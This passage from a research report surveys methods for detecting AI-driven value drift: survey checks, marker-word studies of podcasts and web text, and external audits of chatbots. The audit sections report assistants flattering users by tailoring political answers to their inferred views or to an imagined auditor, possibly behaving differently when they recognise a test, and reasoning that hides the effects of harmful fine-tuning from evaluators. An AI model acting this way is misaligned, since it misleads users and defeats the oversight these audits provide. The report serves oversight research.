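A programme can check whether AI-written responses explain a shift by giving the questionnaire to the leading AI assistants at every wave and keeping their answers. If the survey results have moved away from the assistants' answers, AI-written responses are an unlikely explanation. If the results have moved toward them, researchers can calculate what share of responses would have to be AI-written to produce the shift. When the public's and the assistants' average answers differ by 0.7 SD, a false shift of 0.1 SD requires one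 response in seven to come from AI, which is believable on Mechanical Turk but much less so in a panel recruited by post. Panels allow a further check, because a model without access to a member's answers from last year will have trouble reproducing that person's particular mix of answers.

### Defences and whom they exclude

| Defence | Cost | What it mainly stops | Whom it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
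| Sample drawn from an address register | High | Invented respondents | People who ignore the invitation or do not speak the survey's languages |
| Interview in person | Highest | Nearly all AI use | People who are rarely home or will not admit a stranger |
| Records of copying, pasting and typing | Low | Careless handing over | People who translate or draft elsewhere, and heavy AI users |
| Clear request not to use AI | Almost nothing | Some polishing and some agents | Almost nobody |

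Drawing a survey panel's sample from addresses deters bogus respondents by removing the profit. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) on AI and bogus respondents, Courtney Kennedy calculates that someone running five fake accounts on volunteer panels could in theory make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, answers fewer than two surveys a month and would earn about $22. Members can still use AI to answer, but nobody can do so on a large scale.

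Few people complete the long recruitment process for these panels. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3 percent for one survey of 3,488 members, after counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. The survey ran only in English and Spanish, though Pew lets people answer by telephone because some groups are reluctant to answer online, and 126 did so. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random sampling no longer guarantees an accurate survey. They work for a firm that sells both random and non-random samples, but a 3 percent response rate is a fair reason to check any panel against other evidence.

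Interviewing everyone in person is too expensive for most programmes, but they could interview a random subset of each wave in person and survey the rest online. If the gap between the two groups' answers grows from one wave to the next, AI answers may be the reason. This method can reveal only heavy contamination, because reliably detecting a change of 0.1 SD in the gap takes about 3,100 people in each group in each wave.

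Screening out suspicious respondents is cheaper, but it can easily remove the wrong people. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three methods on 11,114 volunteers who answered a survey in November 2024. Trap questions, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station, removed 18 percent, and a commercial screening service removed nearly half. Both improved the data somewhat. Matching names and addresses to voter records removed 64 percent and made the data slightly worse, because it mostly removed honest people who weren't registered or wanted privacy. These methods were aimed mainly at people clicking at random, and Westwood's results suggest that trap questions would catch far fewer capable AI agents.

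Behavioural traces have a similar weakness. In a pilot by Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something, and some of them may only have wanted a translation. In a drift survey, deleting everyone who seems to have used AI also removes many of the people most exposed to it, whose values may have changed most. It is better to publish the results both with and without these respondents. Blocking paste can lead to poor answers instead. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of the responses were irrelevant or consisted of words like "yes".

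Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. In Xu and Malkin's study, the request reduced suspected AI use on Prolific from 4 people in 50 to none, though the difference could be due to chance. Some commercial agents also completed fewer surveys when the request was included. Claude's browser agent completed 17 of 30 surveys without the request and none with it, while Perplexity's completed 21 without it and 7 with it. The request is unlikely to work as well on agents told to pose as human. A short request for the respondent's own opinions should be enough, without a long warning about AI.

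### Why simulated people cannot replace real ones

Validation studies give little support for avoiding false respondents by having a model answer in people's place. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, then compared the models with simple statistical predictors, including a table of what people with the same characteristics usually answer. No model beat the best of these predictors, and on the World Values Survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The simulated answers were also stereotyped. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the simulated answers. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

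Describing each person in more detail does not seem to solve the problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with AI models of themselves, called digital twins, on 164 outcomes. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the twins predicted their human counterparts only slightly better than a generic chatbot persona did. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* reports that Pew's own twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

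Simulated data can also contain relationships that do not exist. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer as real Lithuanian employees. The models used less of the answer scale than the employees did. Their answers also showed four statistically significant indirect effects (one attitude influencing another through a third) that were absent from the human data. A researcher studying how AI changes values could mistake such an effect for a real mechanism.

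Recent changes in opinion are the hardest for a simulation to capture, and they are what a drift programme needs to find. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that their simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question pollsters ask constantly, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in this result. The pattern is still plausible, because a model is trained on what people have already said and has little information about views they have only begun to form.

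Another problem with simulated societies is that their members often don't start with the values they were assigned. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 AI personas value profiles from the World Values Survey and had them hold some 4,000 conversations. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset, while only 2 to 7 percent drifted later. Someone comparing the final population with the original survey would see a large change in values and might attribute it to the conversations, although most of the change was present before the conversations had any effect. The simulated debaters in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, whose views narrowed as they consulted an AI authority, may have the same problem. A programme can use simulations to decide which shifts to look for, but it still has to ask real people to find out whether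 those shifts have happened.

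## Tracking changes in how people write and speak

Archives of text and speech can fill some of the gaps that surveys leave. People publish articles, post comments and record conversations whether or not a researcher asks them to, and many archives go back well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers can therefore build a baseline for years in which they ran no surveys. However, language reveals values only indirectly, and AI now writes part of the record.

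Researchers usually start with a body of text or speech that covers the years before and after AI assistants arrived. They then find marker words, which models use much more often than people do, and measure how often these appear over time. Some also measure how much the texts differ from one another. Finally, they compare the marker words with words that assistants should not have affected, because any word can become more common for reasons unrelated to AI.

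In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified marker words, which are words that ChatGPT tends to add when it edits. They had ChatGPT models polish human texts, mostly from before ChatGPT, and counted how many texts contained each word before and after. If a word appears in 1 of 1,000 originals and 30 of 1,000 edited versions, the odds of finding it have risen about 31-fold. For "delve", the best-known marker word, the odds rose about 380-fold when GPT-3.5-turbo edited research abstracts.

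### How much of the web AI writes

Web pages are the easiest text to collect, but it is often unclear who wrote them. For the Pew Research Center analysis *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language pages collected between January 2021 and July 2026 through an AI detector. Of the pages collected in July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among those with a known publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent. However, the researchers could date only 10 to 15 percent of pages, and these may not be typical. The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, which is probably close to its error rate.

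*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates the share at about 24 percent in August 2026, based on 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for the errors of several detectors. The two estimates differ in languages, detectors and what they count as AI text, so a programme should use one method consistently and track the trend. On either estimate, marker words could become much more common on the web without any person changing how they write.

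Counts of marker words can also fail to show the spread of AI writing. Bestvater and colleagues measured how often typical AI words, such as "pivotal" and "tapestry", appeared on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2024, then stayed between 24 and 28 for two years. Over those two years, the share of all .com pages with signs of AI writing rose from 3.8 to 9.4 percent. Someone who tracked only the words might have concluded that AI writing had stopped spreading, although the two measures cover different sets of pages.

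### Podcasts before and after ChatGPT

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that a person has changed, because people cannot paste words into a conversation. In the July 2026 version of their study, Yakura and colleagues analysed 824,634 English-language podcast episodes, or about 737,000 hours, published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, and used a classifier trained on human ratings to remove scripted talk. They transcribed every episode with the same software instead of relying on YouTube's own transcripts, in which "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its transcription system.

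The researchers then had to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used a method called synthetic control, which builds the estimate from the use of other words. They started with words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and left out the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", because someone who picks up "delve" may say "explore" less often. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose use had been most similar to that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT, and found the weighted average of their use that best matched it. The same weighted average after November 2022 estimates the use of "delve" without ChatGPT, and the gap between it and the actual use is the estimated effect.

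| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Use in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above the control | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample across all subjects | 9% above | 35% below |

The researchers repeated the procedure with each of the 100 comparison words in place of "delve" to check whether chance could explain the rise in science and technology podcasts. None of these words diverged from its own control as much as "delve" did, relative to how closely each word had matched its control beforehand. The rises in the other rows were less certain, and sports podcasts showed a slight decline.

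Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release, 13 of them clearly so, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, the favoured words showed no such acceleration. The method still assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words, which nobody can guarantee because the tool may affect all language.

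A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a similar pattern with weaker evidence. It compared 20 marker words with 87 of their synonyms in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. After 2022 the marker words were about 23 percent more common on average, while the synonyms rose by only 3 percent. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, close to the 44 percent in the larger study, but this was an increase from about 32 uses to about 50, too few to be statistically significant. Detecting a change of this size in such a rare word requires a very large archive.

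The mix of speakers also has to stay the same. Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022, but episodes of *Lex Fridman* had grown longer. Its share of all words rose from about 21 to 31 percent, so part of any change could reflect how its host and guests talk. A change in topic can also be mistaken for a change in how people speak. "Align" became more common, perhaps because people on technology podcasts were discussing how to align AI with human values.

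### Picking up words from a chatbot

Researchers cannot tell from podcasts whether a speaker got a word from a chatbot, an article or another person, so Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described each picture using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After twelve rounds and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

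This shows that people can adopt a chatbot's vocabulary without realising it. The test came minutes after the game, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts. The researchers note that people pick up words from human conversation partners to a similar degree.

### Measuring variety

Marker words show whether people are borrowing from models, but not whether people's writing is becoming more alike, which Qiu and colleagues proposed as an early sign of lock-in. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues scored the complexity of more than 880,000 texts with five measures, including vocabulary range and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of the scores (the square of the standard deviation).

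In an experiment, the researchers had three models rephrase or correct the grammar of 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that this cut the variance by 21 to 50 percent, or the standard deviation by 11 to 29 percent. Variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve comparisons in the main text. It rose by 23 percent when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts' grammar, although that rise could be due to chance.

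After ChatGPT's release, variance also fell in published stories, abstracts and local news articles. Abstracts had already been growing more alike, but did so faster after the release. For stories and abstracts, months with more AI writing tended to precede falls in variance, but for news the link was not statistically significant. The result for stories is fragile, because the test used 20 months of past values from a series only 83 months long.

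Changes in text length can create a false trend in measures of variety. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressives had not. Three months later, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) withdrew the finding. The original measure rated longer comments as more similar, regardless of content. Conservatives' comments in one forum had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, which made variety appear to grow and then suddenly stop growing.

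Liu exposed the error by replacing each comment with a random one of the same length. This removed any change in content, but the trend remained almost identical. When Liu used all six million comments but compared only those of similar length, the supposed effect shrank from 0.96 to 0.13 SD and was no longer distinguishable from zero. ChatGPT's release date also looked no more important than most of the 2,377 other dates Liu tried. The study could have missed a shift smaller than about half an SD, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

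Every study of variety should run this check first. It matters for the work by Sourati and colleagues too, because vocabulary measures like theirs also depend on length. If AI editing makes texts more similar in length, the variance of those measures can fall even when the writing is otherwise just as varied.

### Why new words do not mean new values

Marker words can show that people are exposed to AI and absorb something from it, but not that they absorb its priorities. A podcaster who starts saying "meticulous" instead of "careful" may care about precision just as much as before, and people in the picture game who switched from "cup" to "mug" changed only the word they used.

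Even words with a moral meaning are weak evidence of what an individual values. Sourati and colleagues compared posts by 2,691 Facebook users with their answers to a questionnaire about their moral values. Users who cared more about purity wrote more about religion, but the correlation was only 0.21, so concern for purity accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in how much people wrote about religion. Concern for loyalty accounts for about 1 percent of the differences in how much they wrote about family.

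A weak link between how people write and what they value can still be enough to track the average of a large population, provided the link stays constant, but AI editing can change it. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess authors' traits from their original texts, then applied it to AI-edited versions of those texts. It was then more likely to label Republican members of Congress as Democrats, and to rate authors as having stronger moral concerns and less empathy. A monitoring programme that relied on such software could report that the public was becoming more liberal and more moralistic when the only change was that people had started using AI to edit their writing.

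Marker words also become less reliable over time. When GPT-5 edits abstracts, it uses "delve" less often than the human authors did. Speakers may have started avoiding the word too, as its use in podcasts fell after the press began to mention it as a sign of AI. A count can therefore fall because people are avoiding a word they associate with AI, even if they take as much advice from AI as before. A programme should make a new list for each major model and keep counting the old words. It will also need separate lists for each language. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), which examines news writing, notes that most research on how models affect language covers only English.

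### Reasons, moral terms and positions

The reasons people give reveal more about their values than their vocabulary does. Someone who turns down a job "because my partner would be lonely" reveals a priority whether or not they use any marker words. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them were allowed to use an AI model. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among those who had the model write much of the text than among people without AI. The heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion. However, participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

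AI editing can change a writer's conclusion without the writer asking for it. Abdulhai and colleagues had models edit 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked only to correct the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

This seems to contradict Sourati and colleagues, who found that rewriting preserved meaning. Their main evidence was a similarity score, which was above 0.95 for 87 percent of texts. Such scores are hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated texts score, and random pairs of comments scored about 0.92 on Liu's original measure. Four of the researchers also judged 20 pairs of stories and found the meaning almost unchanged, but small edits that barely affect a story's meaning could reverse an argument. Researchers who want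 to track positions have to record what each text concludes.

The criteria people use to judge something are evidence of what they value. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detector attributed to AI. The reviews attributed to AI put less weight on clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce the work, and their scores were about a point higher. If reviewers submit AI-written text as their own, the conference's standards can change before any reviewer's values do.

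In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure the range of positions in a debate. They collected 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates, and asked five AI models the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which ones substantially overlapped. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' arguments. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine people argued this, and others wrote about advertising, cultural differences and religious purification.

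The newspaper probably invited people who disagreed, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary writers. The essays show how models argue, but not whether people have begun to argue like them. To find that out, a programme could apply the same method every year to letters to a newspaper or responses to public consultations. It would need to compare equal numbers of texts each time, because an argument is more likely to have a match in a larger collection.

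Counting moral terms is simpler, but it needs a lot of text. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) analysed group discussions with AI teammates and found that 71 percent of messages contained no moral words. Words about care were somewhat more common in groups with a contrarian AI teammate than in the control groups, so an AI system's manner may affect which moral terms come up.

Researchers can also score the political slant and tone of what people write. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that political comments on Reddit became more slanted but less hostile after ChatGPT's release. People may have used ChatGPT to write some of those comments, so the comments could have changed even if the people posting them did not. Liu's experience is also a reason to test many other dates before attributing a change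 to ChatGPT.

A survey panel could connect language to values more directly. Each year, its members could explain aloud, without AI, what they would do about the job offer in another city, and researchers could compare each member's reasons with their answers to the PVQ-RR. Suppose 40 percent of people mention the partner's wishes in the first year. Detecting a fall to 35 percent would take about 1,470 people per wave if each wave sampled new people, and probably fewer with a panel.

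## Auditing AI assistants from outside

A platform audit records what AI assistants tell people, whereas surveys and text archives record what people think and how they write. An auditor outside the company asks an assistant questions, scores the answers and repeats the test later. If an assistant began to give salary more space than family in its advice about job offers, the auditor could find out roughly when that started, how large the change was and which users received the new advice.

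An audit can measure what advice users are exposed to, but not what they take from it. The covert arguments that Velez and his co-authors tested barely moved users' views, while the models that Rahman and colleagues told not to advocate any value still shifted users' priorities briefly. Programmes need audits because no user can measure this exposure alone.

### Repeating a fixed set of questions

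The simplest audit is to ask the same questions of an assistant at regular intervals and of every new version. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked the same questions twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, using consumer chat apps. The five set-ups were Mistral's assistant, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet, and Claude Opus at two effort settings. Each scored the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions on Americans on a scale of −5 to +5, and the size of the benefit of 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale of 1 to 5.

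When Vasilyev ran the same list twice in a row, an assistant's two scores for an action differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Scores from one day to the next differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than that, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list every day but kept the same order for both runs within a day. One more day of news could hardly have changed the judgement of a law passed years earlier. An auditor who ran a list once in spring and once in autumn, in different orders, could mistake the effect of shuffling for drift.

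Auditors can separate drift from noise by first comparing the assistant with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Two samples from an unchanged model should show no real difference, so any gap between them is noise. In Vasilyev's data, the gap grew beyond this noise by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days, except for Mistral, whose service changed. Different models disagreed by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day, so switching to another company's assistant usually changed a judgement more than waiting 24 days.

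News complicates these comparisons, because an assistant that searches the web may change its answers for good reason. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They separated questions that the campaign could affect from questions whose answers should have stayed the same. If answers to the second group change, the model or the software around it has probably changed. The study found gradual drift and abrupt shifts, some with no known explanation. *Changing Tunes* followed answers to 200 political questions for 36 weeks. The answers moved slightly to the right, often when a new version was released, and became more hedged.

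Political opinions are easier to score than values, and most repeated audits concern politics. Kaplan cites one exception, a 2026 study by Naser that tracked changes in moral values across successive versions of 14 models.

### Changes that nobody announces

Vasilyev identified three changes in the services during the month. On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new interface, and at first the only visible sign was a renamed option. From that day, the assistant's scores for presidential actions averaged 2.5 points from zero instead of 3.2, and its stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. On six other days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cut-off date, wrote longer comments, and rated the reforms as less important and less contested.

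The third change left even less trace. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores on five of the seven days before Anthropic released its successor, then returned to normal. Neither the model's answers about itself nor its published instructions explained the episode. The answers on 1 October matched those from early September, but an auditor who tested Opus 5 only on 18 September and 1 October would have found a clear change and might have reported that Anthropic had made the model bolder.

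Users noticed when Grok began raising a political claim in unrelated conversations in May 2025, but subtler changes can be detected only with regular records. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring for this reason. Metaxa and Engler's system, AI Watchman, sends the same queries on hundreds of topics every week. In 2025 it recorded that GPT-5 refused more queries about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, and that the refusal rate returned to its usual level a week later. They caution that such timing cannot prove a cause. A weekly test can also fall on an unusual day, so a monitoring programme should spread its questions over several days in each period. It should also keep every raw answer.

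### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor collects advice on dilemmas such as the job offer and counts the share of answers that favour career over family. By the same standard as for surveys, the number of independent answers needed from each version to detect a rise is

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. For a rise from 50 to 55 percent, that is about 1,560 answers per version.

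Asking the assistant about the job offer 1,560 times would not meet this requirement. It would give a precise figure for the job offer but no information about how the assistant answers someone deciding whether to care for a parent. Answers to one question resemble each other because they respond to the same details, and rewording the question changes little. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most questions but counted each question and its paraphrases as one independent unit.

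The table shows how much this matters when an auditor collects 1,600 answers from each version, using the same questions for both. It assumes that differences between questions account for half the variation in answers, and that the new version's effect varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Different questions | Times the auditor asks each | Smallest average shift the audit would usually detect |
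|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13 points |
| 100 | 16 | 6.6 points |
| 400 | 4 | 4.5 points |
| 1,600 | 1 | 3.8 points |

With only 20 questions, an auditor could not detect an average shift smaller than about 12.5 points, no matter how many times each question was repeated. Repeating questions is enough only if the auditor cares about just those 20. It is also useful in a null test, which needs at least two answers to some of the questions.

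Combining many values into one score can hide changes in individual values. In an early run of Kaplan's test, the overall score for seven traits did not change, although two of the traits had shifted clearly. An audit plan, like a survey plan, should therefore name the values it will report separately.

### Scripted users and test accounts

Anonymous questions cannot show whether an assistant treats people differently, so some auditors invent users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems on five topics. The invented user chatted for seven messages and, in most conversations, revealed a randomly assigned view, such as strong opposition to abortion. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The scripts differed only in the user's views. Two AI models scored the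 assistant's position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Average position, from the lowest to the highest group of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Near the middle |
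| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and its answers leaned toward the user's view. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users but in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Auditors often score a refusal as a neutral 5, which would have made every system except GPT-5.5 look balanced.

The same method would have hidden a change between versions of Grok. With refusals scored as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72 in July. But among answers that took a position, those given to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2 for Grok 3 and between 3.9 and 4.7 for Grok 4.3. Both models favoured restrictions when they answered conservatives. If these answers influenced anyone, Grok 3 would have moved its users' views further apart, while Grok 4.3 would have moved most of its users' views in the same direction.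 Researchers surveying users would need to look for a wider spread of views in the first case and a shifted average in the second.

Timoneda also included two useful checks. Asking each system to guess the user's politics confirmed that it had registered the identity. Asking about pineapple on pizza showed that all six systems would adapt to a user's taste when nothing was at stake. Without the pizza question, finding that a system's answers on abortion didn't change with the user might have meant only that the system never adapted to anyone.

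Timoneda's users had no history beyond one conversation, but auditors of social media have built accounts with longer histories. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) trained 20 TikTok accounts to look left- or right-leaning, then checked which videos TikTok recommended to them before measuring anything else. Seventeen accounts passed this check. In a pilot, passively watching partisan videos had not been enough to train the accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X, each operated by an AI agent with a fixed character. It varied the age, gender or location of accounts with the same character, changing one attribute at a time. An auditor of chatbots could use both techniques by building up an account's memory over several weeks, checking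 what the assistant had stored, and then changing a single fact about the user.

### Assistants that guess who is asking

Even an anonymous question gives a model clues about who wrote it. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with those of Democratic- and Republican-leaning Americans. On 500 divisive questions, with no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' 70 to 77 percent of the time. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the questions were presented as coming from "a conservative Republican", but rose only to between 85 and 93 percent when they were presented as coming from a progressive Democrat.

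In a separate test, 94 percent of the models' replies described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. On the most divisive questions, the models indicated 75 percent of the time that an anonymous asker wanted the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual audit partly measures how a model adjusts its answers to suit an imagined auditor. They acknowledge that a model's report about the asker may not reflect how it produced its answer. The result is also lopsided partly because the anonymous answers started near the Democratic end. Even so, the swing is too large for one anonymous questionnaire to capture what different users hear.

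This bias would cancel out of a comparison between versions if it stayed constant, but newer models may recognise tests more easily. Their scores could then change even if their advice to ordinary users did not. Kaplan checked for this in two small models and found that answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the largest commercial models. As a precaution, auditors can take some questions from real conversations, keeping the typing errors and irrelevant details, and check whether the answers show the same trend as those to the standard questions.

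Kaplan also found that reasoning before answering can hide a change. One of the models received further training on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned first, its answers looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Auditors should record the reasoning setting and, where the service allows it, test with reasoning both on and off.

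### Conversations donated by real users

Scripted users ask only what an auditor thinks of asking, so researchers can also invite people to donate their real conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 138,231 ChatGPT conversations from 300 people, who used their right under European data protection law to obtain their own records. The files include dates and model names, so researchers can follow one person's conversations across model versions. The study examines how people's use of ChatGPT evolves, not their values, but an auditor could score similar records for how often the assistant's advice about work focuses on status or family.

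The donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded occasional users, and people willing to share private chats may be unusual in other ways. Public collections have similar problems. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses several of them to study political conversation and warns that none is a random sample. WildChat users had agreed that researchers could publish their chats, so they may have avoided using it for private matters such as marital problems.

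Donated conversations are also hard to compare over time. If the advice in them becomes more career-minded, the assistant may have changed, or people may be asking more about their careers. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) used a design that avoids this problem. Participants pasted 13 set questions into their own ChatGPT accounts, and the researchers asked them to share their standing instructions and what ChatGPT had stored about them. A survey panel could do the same every year to see how its members' own assistants answer identical questions.

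### The app, the developer interface and memory

Most large audits use the developer interface (the API), which lets a program send thousands of questions. Timoneda reached the three commercial systems this way and ran the three open ones on local machines. The consumer app may add other instructions, filters, web search and a memory of the user. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares the two routes and finds that scores from the API do not reliably carry over to the app.

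An assistant's app and API can give very different answers. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, ChatGPT's app and API shared no source websites in 60.9 percent of paired answers, and Gemini's shared none in 43.4 percent. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o directed users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. Overall, ChatGPT-4o behaved better in the app than through the API, but ChatGPT-5 behaved worse in the app, by a smaller margin. No fixed correction can therefore turn API results into app results. An audit programme can use the API to ask large numbers of questions, but it should also put a random sample of them to the app each time and check whether the gap has changed.

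Memory also makes clean tests differ from ordinary use. Metaxa and Engler note that ChatGPT gained a memory feature in 2024 and that most of its competitors followed. Vasilyev used a fresh temporary chat for every run, which makes the days comparable but doesn't show what an assistant would say to someone it has advised for a year. A fresh-chat audit would not detect a change in how an assistant uses stored memories, so auditors also need some long-running test accounts or volunteers.

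### Who decides what counts as neutral

An auditor has to choose a reference point before judging whether an assistant is slanted. Before collecting any data, Timoneda set 4 to 6 as neutral on abortion but 10, full agreement with the scientific consensus, as the right answer on climate change. An answer that favoured resolving Catalan independence within Spain's constitution counted as leaning toward Spain, though some people would call it neutral. The choice of questions also matters. Vasilyev selected the presidential actions with help from Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, and acknowledges that the list may reflect what that model treats as important.

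*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a project led by Serina Chang and Jonathan Stray, measures neutrality by asking people with different political positions whether they approve of an assistant's answers. This lets today's public set the standard instead of the auditor, but the public's approval can mislead if assistants have already influenced its views. A programme that monitors drift can avoid much of the dispute over neutrality by measuring change from an assistant's earliest recorded version, without calling any version neutral, but it must still choose what to measure. For example, an auditor who only compares how much space the advice gives to career and partner will not notice if religious duty disappears from it.

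### Access that depends on the company

Outsiders can test a model only while the company offers it. Grok 3 is no longer available, so Timoneda could compare it with Grok 4.3 only by having saved the earlier conversations. Metaxa and Engler point out that social media companies gave researchers access on changing and increasingly restrictive terms, and that AI companies have the same reason to restrict access, since the data may lead to public criticism.

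A company's terms of service can also forbid automated testing. For their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues relied on a US court decision that they read as allowing researchers to break such terms, and they checked their approach with a law clinic. A company could still close test accounts or limit how many questions researchers can send from them. Outside researchers could use the company's conversation records to answer many questions that they can't answer through audits, but they can see those records only if the company agrees or the law requires it.

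### What European law adds

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The designation applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the added duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

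| DSA article | What it provides | Use for studying value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | OpenAI must assess systemic risks from its service, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors and mental well-being | Could reveal which long-term effects OpenAI has considered |
| 35 | OpenAI must take measures to reduce those risks | Gives outsiders specific measures to test |
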